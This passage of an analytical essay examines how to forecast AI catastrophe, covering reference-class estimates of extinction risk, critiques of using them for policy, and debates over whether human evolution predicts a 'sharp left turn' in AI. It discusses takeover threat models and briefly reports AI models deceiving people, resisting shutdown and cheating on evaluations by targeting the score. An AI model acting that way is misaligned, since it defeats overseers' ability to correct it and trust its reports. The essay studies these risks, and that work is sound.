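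De Finetti's account avoids the problem because it requires only coherence. But Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide action. If we add that beliefs should match frequencies, we have to say which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues, in a reply to the philosopher Fuller, that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts ought to constrain that belief.

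Hájek himself responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. We ask for the chance that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, rather than for his unconditional chance. A forecaster could likewise give one probability of extinction given that advanced AI resembles a new dominant species, and another given that it resembles earlier inventions. People who disagree about AI might accept both figures, but they would still have to decide which one to act on.

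### Reference class tennis

The Less Wrong forum contributor taw proposed dismissing the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky usually means an explosive increase in machine intelligence. Taw classed it with other beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and claimed that such beliefs had never come true. Even if that is correct, it does not justify a forecast of zero, because Laplace's rule still gives the next case a chance of about 1% after a hundred failures in a row.

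The record also depends on what counts as a new world. Someone who predicted in 1800 that machines would transform ordinary life would have been right, so taw's claim that predictions of a new world have always failed holds only if we leave such people out. Failed prophecies are some evidence about how easily people come to believe in a new world, but we can learn little about machines from them.

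Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* replies with a rival class. He would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, two events that changed how complicated things come into being. On that comparison, people who expect things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious. Hanson's class of farming and industry supports a third forecast. Yudkowsky called this exchange of classes "reference class tennis", and was no happier with his own choice than with the others.

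He objected that people could defend any of the three classes after the event. If a single AI system improved itself explosively, they would say the case had resembled the origin of life all along. If the whole world economy sped up, they would compare it to farming, and if nothing happened, they would cite the failed prophecies. Which resemblance matters becomes clear only after the event, when a forecast is no longer useful.

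Yudkowsky accepted the experiments behind the outside view. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, although they answered correctly when asked when they usually finished. He required that the new case differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, a weaker condition than he had set in 2005. House extensions and railways can meet this condition. The classes proposed for AI have far too few members, and those members differ too much, for anyone to show that they meet it.

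Hanson answered in the comments that outside and inside views differ by degree. Outside views tend to use surface features that have proved useful in many settings, whereas inside views use less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing how well people had predicted using concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". That would be a fair way to settle the dispute, but it requires a record of earlier predictions made with each concept, and neither man supplied one.

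### What "outside view" came to cover

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once urged people to use the outside view far more, but later argued that they should stop using the term. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any claim that sounded like science fiction, as well as to using reference classes. He had also heard people describe Cotra's model of AI timelines as an outside view and as an inside view.

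Kokotajlo did not object to most of these methods, only to people using the reputation of one to justify another. The experiments on students and building projects support looking up what happened in similar cases, but not moving a forecast ten years later because AI researchers seem excitable, since nobody has tested how large such a correction should be. One person told him that any attempt to understand AI takeoff had to use the outside view because nobody had ever seen AI take off. He thought this was backwards, because an outside view works best when there are many past cases.

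Other forecasters replied that the boundary is less sharp than this suggests. Even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years has to judge that this year is similar enough, though that is much easier than judging what AI resembles. Some also thought that most people still pay too little attention to base rates, and might replace bad reasoning from reference classes with bad reasoning from details. Neither reply defeats Kokotajlo's proposal, which asks only that people name the method they used. If they name a reference class, others can ask why they chose it.

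### Five classes for human extinction

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to answer that question for the risk from AGI that surpasses human abilities. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), he collected dozens of estimates and sorted them into broad reference classes. Five of the classes give figures for human extinction within 50 years, which he used as forecasts for 2070.

Freitas-Groff summarised each class with two weighted averages, an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean. Without weights, an arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff applied the geometric mean to odds rather than probabilities, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small.

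| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI systems so far | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction risks | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The species class starts from the half of all megafauna (very large animal) species that died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other that had caused an extinction. The rate falls to 6.25% if we average over great apes, and to 0.11% if we average over primates, of which he counted 450 species. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead gives 67% for humans, 17% for great apes and 0.9% for primates. The same prehistoric extinctions therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of about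 600.

He also had to decide how much an AI could do in 50 years. If it acted only as fast as early humans spread, it would cause almost no extinctions. If its speed depended on how much computation it performed, it could have an effect as large as the whole prehistoric extinction. He combined the two assumptions into an average, which the document gives as 8.24% in one place and 6.69% in another, so the decimal places are unreliable.

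For the inventions class, he counted technologies that a reasonable person might once have feared would end humanity. None did. He combined this record with the Jeffreys prior, a relative of the rule that Davidson adapted for arrival dates. After n harmless inventions, it gives the next one a chance of

1 / (2n + 2)

of causing extinction. The answer depends almost entirely on how someone counts. Nine broad categories of threatening invention give 5%, while about 81 separate inventions give 0.6%.

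Surviving nine categories of invention does not show that they were safe. If each had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving all nine. A selection effect makes the record even weaker evidence, because people can only look back on it if humanity survived.

The known risks are mostly asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics, biological weapons and nuclear war. Researchers have at least some data or physical theory for these, and the resulting estimates are tiny. Freitas-Groff thought these estimates were probably too low as a guide to AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, while a system pursuing a goal might. He put little trust in the two remaining classes. In one, none of the curves he fitted to deaths caused by AI systems passed a statistical test. In the other, he had to judge whether a car recall is comparable to an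 AI catastrophe.

### What the weights change

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, then to the known risks, and much less to everything else. Weights of 50% for the species class, 30% for the known risks, and 20% split equally among the other three classes produce nearly the same overall arithmetic mean as his. The table shows the effect of changing these illustrative weights.

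| Species | Known risks | Other three together | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.84% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.0054% |

The first four rows differ by less than a factor of five, even though one leaves out the species class. Large estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, so small changes in the weight of tiny estimates hardly matter. Even a 1% weight on the species class adds 0.07% to the mean, about 12 times the whole average for known risks.

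Changing the kind of average has a much larger effect, lowering Freitas-Groff's overall figure from 3.75% to 0.032%. If the classes are rival theories about what kind of event AI is, and each weight is the probability that a theory is right, probability theory requires the arithmetic mean. For example, a person who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed should give heads a 75% chance. But the weights here came from intuition about how informative each class is, so they probably don't represent the chance that each theory is right.

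Freitas-Groff concluded that different ways of combining the classes support estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He agreed that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but he did not think this made the exercise pointless, because some classes are more plausible than others and the range of results shows which assumptions a forecaster needs for a high or a low estimate. Only the megafauna that died out after humans arrived gave him an extinction rate well into double figures. Someone who believes that AI will more likely than not kill everyone therefore needs either that comparison or an argument that does not use reference classes.

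The best use of the exercise is to turn a vague dispute about AI into the narrower question of whether humans are a good guide to what a more capable species does or a rare exception among intelligent animals.

The range is less useful as a limit on reasonable opinion. It covers only the classes that Freitas-Groff chose, and he could choose only from what has happened or what people have already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have failed to anticipate many of the large harms that advanced AI might cause. It calls the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who observed that people take the largest river they have seen for the largest there is. It proposes generating and refining catastrophe scenarios systematically. This can add possibilities that the historical classes omit,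 but even a vivid scenario does not provide a frequency.

His figures for control of resources are higher, because people, governments and companies have all taken over large shares of the world's resources. The figures range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He acknowledges that these averages combine different kinds of quantities, since some are shares of land or assets and others are the chance that an invention transforms society. They still suggest that extinction alone is too narrow a measure of what AI might do to human control of the future.

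### Risk estimates and government policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that a unique event can have a probability. They object to governments acting on numbers that forecasters cannot justify. Past cases might justify a number, but the quality of this evidence varies. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might change by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough to set a premium. The probability of a Greek exit from the euro is harder to estimate, because the exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit is.

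A theory can sometimes replace precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a similar theory of AI development, so Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can only guess. In a 2022 tournament, after AI experts and people trained in forecasting had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% in the first group and 0.38% in the second.

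A good record in other subjects may not show which forecasters to trust about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it could take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart using a common scoring rule, and a trillion using another. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

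This conclusion is too strong. The calculation behind it averages the scores for all events, most of which are not rare. Someone who looked only at the second forecaster's 1% predictions would find the problem much sooner. Out of 2,000 such predictions in the example, we should expect 20 events, but only about ten would occur. If the predictions were right, ten or fewer events would occur only about 1% of the time. The more serious difficulty is that accuracy about rare floods or bank failures may be no evidence of accuracy about AI.

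Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. If a government forbids companies to publish their AI models, they argue, it owes the people this burdens an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's intuition is not enough. They recommend policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

A reader objected that the uncertainty also applies to the effects of restricting AI development. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They hold that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. This principle is reasonable for ordinary laws, but here it treats continued development as the neutral choice, which people who fear extinction would dispute.

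Another reader pointed out that even with a well-supported estimate of the risk, a government can't judge a safety policy unless it knows what would happen without the policy. For an asteroid, that means calculating the damage if nobody deflects it. AI has no such clear baseline. Companies already try to make their systems do what users want, because a system that ignored its users would be a bad product. Forecasters who agree that the risk is 5% may therefore have assumed very different amounts of safety work.

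Defenders of risk estimates reply that a government cannot avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion by a tenth. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower, even if it has never estimated the risk.

This reply is correct, but it shows only that decisions imply probabilities, not that anyone has a good estimate. Freitas-Groff's two overall averages fall on opposite sides of 0.1%, so whether a government using his work approved the measure would depend on which average it chose. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works best for cheap measures with other benefits, which would be approved at either figure. For an expensive measure whose only benefit is reducing extinction risk, a government has to judge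 which side of the threshold the risk is on, and their advice gives it no way to do so.

### Disagreement about the mechanism

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* supports expressing uncertainty as probabilities, but argues that a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe differs in structure from the chance that a bridge will collapse. Engineers agree on how bridges fail and disagree only about quantities such as the strength of the steel, whereas people who disagree about AI have different accounts of what would cause a catastrophe.

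An event without precedent can therefore still have a canonical probability. Astronomers on a planet that no large object has ever hit might see a moon-sized rock approaching. They could calculate what would happen from laws they had tested on other things, and new measurements of the rock's path would bring their estimates together.

When people disagree about the mechanism, the same evidence can make their estimates diverge. Suppose two forecasters each give a catastrophe a 10% chance, and then an AI system passes a demanding safety test. The first thinks a dangerous system would be clever enough to hide its aims and would pass 95% of the time, while a safe but clumsier one would pass 90% of the time. The second thinks a dangerous system would pass only 40% of the time and a safe one 80%. After the test, the first forecaster's probability rises slightly to 10.5%, while the second's falls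 to 5.3%. Both calculations are correct, and passing more tests of the same kind would widen the gap.

If both accounts of AI predict a piece of evidence equally well, that evidence will not change either forecaster's mind. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the forecasters lack an observation that the two accounts predict differently.

This is a good explanation of why intelligent people with the same information give such different figures, but their figures could still converge. Accounts that agree about the past often make different predictions, which can be tested. The two forecasters could agree beforehand on how to interpret the result of a test, such as examining a system's internal workings for signs of a hidden aim. Whether they can find enough such tests depends on whether there would be warning signs before a catastrophe. If the first clear sign would be the catastrophe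 itself, they might not agree until it was too late to prevent it.

### Probabilities as the output of a method

The boldest reply is that choosing a reference class is not a problem at all. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability comes from a prediction method. Someone reduces a situation to a few features, then uses a model to turn them into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, they had presumably classed her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the frequency. Another method might have given a different figure, and on this view neither would have been the single correct one.

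On this account, a method is useful if its predictions are calibrated, meaning that they add up to the number of events that occur:

p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>d</sub> = number of events that occur

Höltgen says that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because different methods may be calibrated on different sets of events and people can choose one that suits the decisions they face. If a forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30% chance of rain. Suppose a commuter loses three units of comfort by getting wet and one by carrying an unneeded umbrella. Taking the umbrella is then better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, and calibrated forecasts let the commuter work out how well this policy will turn out over the year.

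Höltgen also doubts that Hájek's conditional probabilities remove the need to choose a method. Two mortality tables can give different figures for the same consumptive Englishman of 50, so agreeing on the reference class does not always determine the figure.

This answer is convincing for an insurer or a weather service. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* supports it by arguing that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once. But the paper also argues that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case.

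Höltgen's own mathematics explains why. Suppose a method overestimates by 20 percentage points on average across a large population of events. The share of samples in which its average overestimate looks smaller than five points is at most

e<sup>−d(0.15)²/2</sup>

where d is the number of predictions in the sample. With 500 predictions, fewer than 0.4% of samples would mislead us in this way. With ten, the limit is 89%, and with one it is 99%, which is no protection at all.

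Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to assume for a few very grave events, such as choosing a cancer treatment. Good calibration in the past is still some reason to trust a method's next prediction, and he suggests more caution when the stakes are high and the cases are few. Where nobody has a method they trust, he thinks the situation is better described as Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty that people cannot reduce to a probability.

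His account changes the question about AI but does not remove the difficulty. Instead of finding the class to which the transition truly belongs, a forecaster has to say which events her method has predicted reliably and why they resemble this one. Someone who predicts benchmark scores or company revenues can point to a record that others can check, but no such record can exist for predictions of human extinction.

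## The view that human evolution is the closest precedent

Some people who reject every reference class for AI still think it has one good precedent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, compare the training of an AI with the evolution of humans. Natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced general intelligence without human help. They argue by analogy from this single case rather than averaging over species, as Freitas-Groff did, so the strength of their argument depends on why human evolution turned out as it did.

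### How an argument from analogy works

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living things on them. Mars orbits the sun, turns on its axis and is subject to gravity, like the Earth. The Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out this argument as the philosopher Mary Hesse would have done, in two columns:

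| Earth | Mars |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Supports life | May support life |

Hesse called similarities between the columns horizontal relations and connections within a column vertical relations. She held that vertical relations must be causal. In Reid's case, something about having a moon or turning on an axis would have to help produce life on Earth, and the list alone gives no reason to think so. Hesse also rejected an analogy if the target lacked an essential cause. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid, but on her view the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

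The philosopher Paul Bartha relaxed these requirements in 2010. He asks for a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the further one, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. The connection can be logical as well as causal. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this argument, a mathematician would check whether each step of the proof for squares has a counterpart in three dimensions.

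John Stuart Mill had proposed counting similarities instead. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he thought, there is a 90% chance that they share the next one. But nobody has a definitive list of a thing's properties, and people who favour an analogy tend to list the similarities. Some similarities also weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. These microbes are stronger evidence for life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder to sustain.

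A customer with records of twenty house extensions can predict a delay from how many ran late, without knowing why they did. Someone with only one precedent can't estimate a frequency, so they need to know what caused the outcome to predict whether it will happen again.

### The two inferences from human evolution

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn", in which some team eventually builds an AI that generalises far beyond its training. He expects this AI to master fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. He does not expect it to need training for its most impressive feats, since humanity reached the moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers.

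He expects the AI's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend, to fail "in the same stroke". Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives). They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

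Soares cites the speed of the human rise to answer the common objection that governments or other large organisations will have slightly weaker AIs that can keep any single AI in check. He says progress was "sharply kinked" in the one real example of developing intelligence. Once humans had machines, they far surpassed other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they could carry. He adds that a sharp left turn does not require an AI to redesign itself, because humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

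Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) explains why training might give a mind the intended abilities without the intended goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing in training corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour there and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Soares similarly argues that many kinds of training lead to the same ways of thinking, while nothing comparable leads a mind to the goals its developers prefer. The analogy depends on this vertical relation between optimisation and divergent goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares hold is present in both natural selection and AI training.

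Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more emphasis on motives. According to Carlsmith's summary in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), they argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training. More powerful AIs with these drives would then behave catastrophically, and people would have only one attempt at preventing this. Carlsmith calls natural selection one of their favourite points of reference.

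### Pope's account of the human leap

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities rose abruptly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the cause was peculiar to evolution:

1. An animal learns throughout its life, but its learning dies with it. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those slightly.
2. Learning is much faster than selection. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes one step.
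3. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.
4. Human abilities therefore leapt because culture removed a bottleneck. The brain itself had been improving smoothly.
5. AI developers do not have this bottleneck. They spend most of their computation on training one large model, rather than on creating and deleting millions of small ones, so there is no vast store of wasted learning to release.

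Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that reusing the old work would add little because each leading model uses so much more computation than the last. If every model used four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest.

Pope compares the sharp left turn to a fault in another company's cars. If investigators find that a firm's cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, other carmakers can avoid the problem by not using landmines, and they have no reason to fear that cars in general tend to explode. Pope argues that, similarly, if we understand what caused the human leap and that cause is absent from AI development, human evolution is no evidence of how fast AI will progress.

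He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human leap, and notes that researchers can already experiment with early versions of each.

### Whether AI research restores the mechanism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that these two processes closely resemble the one Pope had just described. People who work out how to teach others improve the training of the next generation, much as an AI might improve the training of other AIs. An AI that gathers useful data resembles an adult who prepares lessons for children. If culture produced the human leap by these means, AI research by AI might produce another.

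Pope answered that the first resemblance is weak and the second moderate, but that nobody should estimate the risk from the degree of resemblance. He would build a causal model of each process, use human history to revise his beliefs about any causes they share, and then work out what follows for AI. One shared cause is that a more powerful learning process, run for longer, makes more progress. This implies a leap in human evolution, where culture suddenly made use of a great deal of learning that had been wasted, but in AI development it implies only that larger training runs will keep producing better models. Pope added that a sharp left turn requires existing alignment methods to fail, in addition to rapid progress.

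This answer is consistent with Bartha's conditions, and it defeats any argument that predicts a leap in AI merely because AI research resembles culture. It does not show that progress will be smooth if AI does AI research. That depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research, and we can't estimate that from human evolution.

Since Pope wrote, companies have started training models to reason at length about a problem and rewarding them according to the result. A reader of Pope's post asked whether this restores the two levels of evolution, with a long inner process for each step of the outer one. Another reader pointed out that developers can train a model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes, and that the model does not return to a blank state after each problem. The inner process is also much shorter. If a model wrote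 50,000 words or word fragments before each reward, that would still be about 24,000 times fewer steps than Pope's 1.2 billion.

### How settled is the biology?

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, objected to the first part of Pope's condition, that we understand what caused the human leap. Animals have many ways of passing information to their offspring besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their young through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which could support much imitation. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly. Kulveit therefore doubted that a huge advantage of this kind had gone unused until humans appeared.

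Pope could reply that having a dam does not teach an animal how to build one, and that hormones carry far less information than speech. But by his own arithmetic, if chimpanzees pass on one part in 100,000 of what they learn, a tenth of the share he assumes for people, their culture should advance about 12,000 times as fast as their genes. Nobody has observed anything like that, so either chimpanzees pass on much less, or the human leap required something more than passing on knowledge.

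Kulveit suggested that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. Once ideas and practices spread faster than they died out, people could collectively discover things like fire and the division of labour. He imagined a spell only 128 bits long, about the length of a short phrase, that gives a great advantage to anyone who repeats it exactly. A species might be able to pass on far more than 128 bits for ages and still gain nothing until somebody stumbled on the spell. If human history was like this, the leap came from a discovery, not from being able to pass on more information, and we cannot rule out similar discoveries by AI.

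In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them, whereas Pope's explanation deals mainly with sharing. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not carry out this whole process to any significant degree. A scientist who notices an error changes her mind permanently, and the next textbook leaves the error out, but a model that identifies an error in a conversation does not correct its stored knowledge.

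That comparison is less clear in 2026. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, so some of what one model works out now helps to produce the next, although people still supervise the work. Current systems therefore share more of the mechanism behind human progress than those of 2023 did, whether Pope or Byrnes is right about what that mechanism is. Byrnes expected AI to acquire the rest of it gradually, over perhaps a couple of years, rather than in a single training run.

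### Whether humans count as a failure

The second inference, that a trained mind may not pursue what its training selected for, depends on humans being an example of this. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued that they are not. As Byrnes summarises their case, humans are doing well by the standard of natural selection, because they have not died out, most people still want children, and our descendants may one day settle other planets.

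Byrnes answers with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness. She cannot make them care about fitness directly, so she gives them pain, hunger and a liking for sweet food, then tests them in Africa at that time. They do well. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraceptives. Most countries have too few births to maintain their populations, and nobody offers their life savings to become a sperm donor, even though donating could greatly increase their genetic fitness. Whether Ev would be pleased depends on what the storyteller decides she wanted. But she would certainly be surprised, and Byrnes thinks AI developers may be surprised in the same way.

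Both sides describe humans correctly but use different standards. Cannell and Grace ask whether the species has flourished. Soares asks whether individual people aim at fitness, and population size does not settle that. Biologists measure fitness relative to other members of the species, so average fitness stays the same whether humanity grows or shrinks. For AI, the right standard depends on how much deviation people can tolerate. If people only need an AI's behaviour to overlap with what they intended, the human case is fairly encouraging. The case is much less encouraging if they need the AI to keep obeying one instruction, such as allowing itself to be shut down, after discovering ways around that instruction.

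Pope rejects the comparison on other grounds. The comparison treats humans as minds that natural selection trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one, but a child born today learns from modern surroundings from the start. Pope therefore sees ancient and modern people as products of two training runs on different data, and finds it unsurprising that they behave differently. Mowshowitz did not find this reassuring, because developers also keep training new models on new data. Pope replied that a system's motives must come from its data and training conditions, since they have no other possible source.

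Pope's distinction explains much of the difference between ancient and modern people. It does not explain why adults sometimes turn against drives they already have, as when someone takes a drug to suppress their appetite. Byrnes gives several examples of this kind, in which someone with settled drives gets a new option and changes their behaviour within one lifetime. These cases are closer to what Soares fears from AI.

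### Concepts that natural selection did not have

Carlsmith points out another difference. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. An AI model starts its training on an enormous amount of human writing, so it soon has to understand what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. When developers later reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty for the training to act on. Carlsmith thinks this makes human concepts more likely to shape the model's motives.

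*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that Claude 4.5 Opus can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness, but that a model may understand what its developers want and still not adhere to it. Biologists, for example, understand genetic fitness and still use contraceptives. But the human case supports this warning less strongly than it seems to, because people learn to enjoy food and sex long before they learn about fitness, whereas a model learns the concept of honesty before its developers start rewarding it.

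Carlsmith also disputes the step from strange motives to catastrophe. An image-recognition program can mistake a slightly altered picture of one thing for something else entirely, an error no person would make, and still work well enough for practical use. Similarly, an AI with some odd motives might reliably refuse to seize power. It would need perfect motives only if people intended to let it run the world without correction, which he thinks they should not attempt. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives. He wrote the essay shortly before he joined Anthropic.

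By November 2025, he had seen models deceive people and resist shutdown, but mostly in pursuit of recognisable goals, such as finishing a task. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat in METR's 2026 tests look similar. The model seems to have aimed at the score rather than the ability it was meant to measure, much as people enjoy sweetness without needing the calories. This is evidence that training can miss its target, but weak evidence for the alien drives described in the book.

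*The Selfish Machine* instead compares AI development to domestication, in which people choose which animals to breed and can favour docility and obedience. Companies likewise choose which models to keep, so even fierce competition between them need not produce selfish AIs. The paper accepts that the danger would be grave if AIs went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. Domestication matches current practice better than natural selection does, because AI developers have intentions and can check their results. But breeders have never had to control an animal more intelligent than themselves, which is the situation that worries Soares.

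### Comparing the mechanisms

The table lists the main similarities that people claim between human evolution and AI, along with the mechanism that each one depends on.

| Claimed similarity | Mechanism in human evolution | Do systems of 2025 and 2026 share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A slow process builds a fast learner | Selection acts once a generation, while brains learn throughout life | Mostly no. Training changes the model directly, although rewards for long reasoning bring back some of the two-level structure |
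| Learning suddenly starts to accumulate | Culture saves knowledge that would have died with its owner | Mostly no. Models start with humanity's written knowledge |
| Each generation improves the next | People choose good ideas, teach them and build on them | Partly, and more in 2026 than in 2025. Models do a growing share of AI research, under supervision |
| The mind does not aim at what selection favours | Selection rewards behaviour and cannot instil the concept of fitness | Partly. Rewards still act on behaviour, but models already have the relevant concepts |
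| New options reveal the difference | Technology offers pleasure without reproduction | Partly. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, but people can observe and retrain them |

Pope's objection is strongest against the first two similarities, which would be needed for an abrupt leap with the same cause as the human one. The third could produce rapid progress in another way. The last two moderately support the inference about goals. That inference does not depend on a leap, since a mind could acquire unintended goals even if its abilities grew slowly.

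### What one precedent can show

Human evolution proves that a process without foresight can produce general intelligence, and that a mind can understand what shaped it without adopting that as its goal. One case is enough to prove that both are possible.

Bartha holds that an analogy can make a conclusion plausible but can never give it substantial support, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *By Parallel Reasoning*. This is too strict when we know that the same mechanism operates in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. But nobody has such equations for natural selection and AI training.

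Mowshowitz argued that the human case is evidence about AI. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, we would worry less, so the history we observe should make us worry more. Pope replied that, given everything he believed about learning, the alternative history was close to impossible. An observation that was bound to occur provides no evidence, so the two disagree over how likely the human leap was if minds have no general tendency to advance abruptly.

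We can combine Pope's explanation with Kulveit's doubts about it. Suppose that a general tendency would have made the human leap certain. Without one, the leap would still have been certain if Pope's explanation is right, but would have had only a 10% chance if it is wrong. A forecaster who starts with even odds on a general tendency then gets these results:

| Confidence in Pope's explanation | Likelihood ratio from the human leap | Probability of a general tendency |
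|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 84% |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that Kulveit's objection matters even if his theory is wrong. Pope's conclusion that evolution provides no evidence requires complete confidence in his explanation, which the biology does not justify. Someone who thinks his explanation is more likely than not should still give the human leap a little weight. Even if the leap reflected a general tendency, that would not guarantee an abrupt rise in AI, because current training methods might lack the conditions for it.

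Counting other species does not settle the second inference either. Kulveit notes that evolution kept the brains of nearly all other animals mostly in line with their fitness, so humans are a single exception among a huge number of cases. But no other animal can reason about fitness or invent a contraceptive. If humans diverged because they can, the other species provide little reassurance about a highly capable AI.

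Chemists can usually test their analogies. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might share morphine's other effects, and tests on animals and then people showed it was a good painkiller. AI researchers can test the inference about goals similarly, by training models towards a known target and then giving them new options. The sharp left turn is harder to test in advance. Soares admits that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early evidence has already appeared.

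## How generalisations from one planetary system and one biosphere have fared

Soares and Pope draw inferences from human evolution that nobody can check against a second species that built a civilisation. Scientists have been able to test some other generalisations from a single example. Until the 1990s, astronomers knew only the planets orbiting the sun, but they have since found thousands more. Biologists still know of only one biosphere, but they have rerun small parts of evolution in the laboratory.

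### Giant planets in the wrong place

In the eighteenth century, the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode promoted a formula for the planets' distances from the sun:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2<sup>m</sup>

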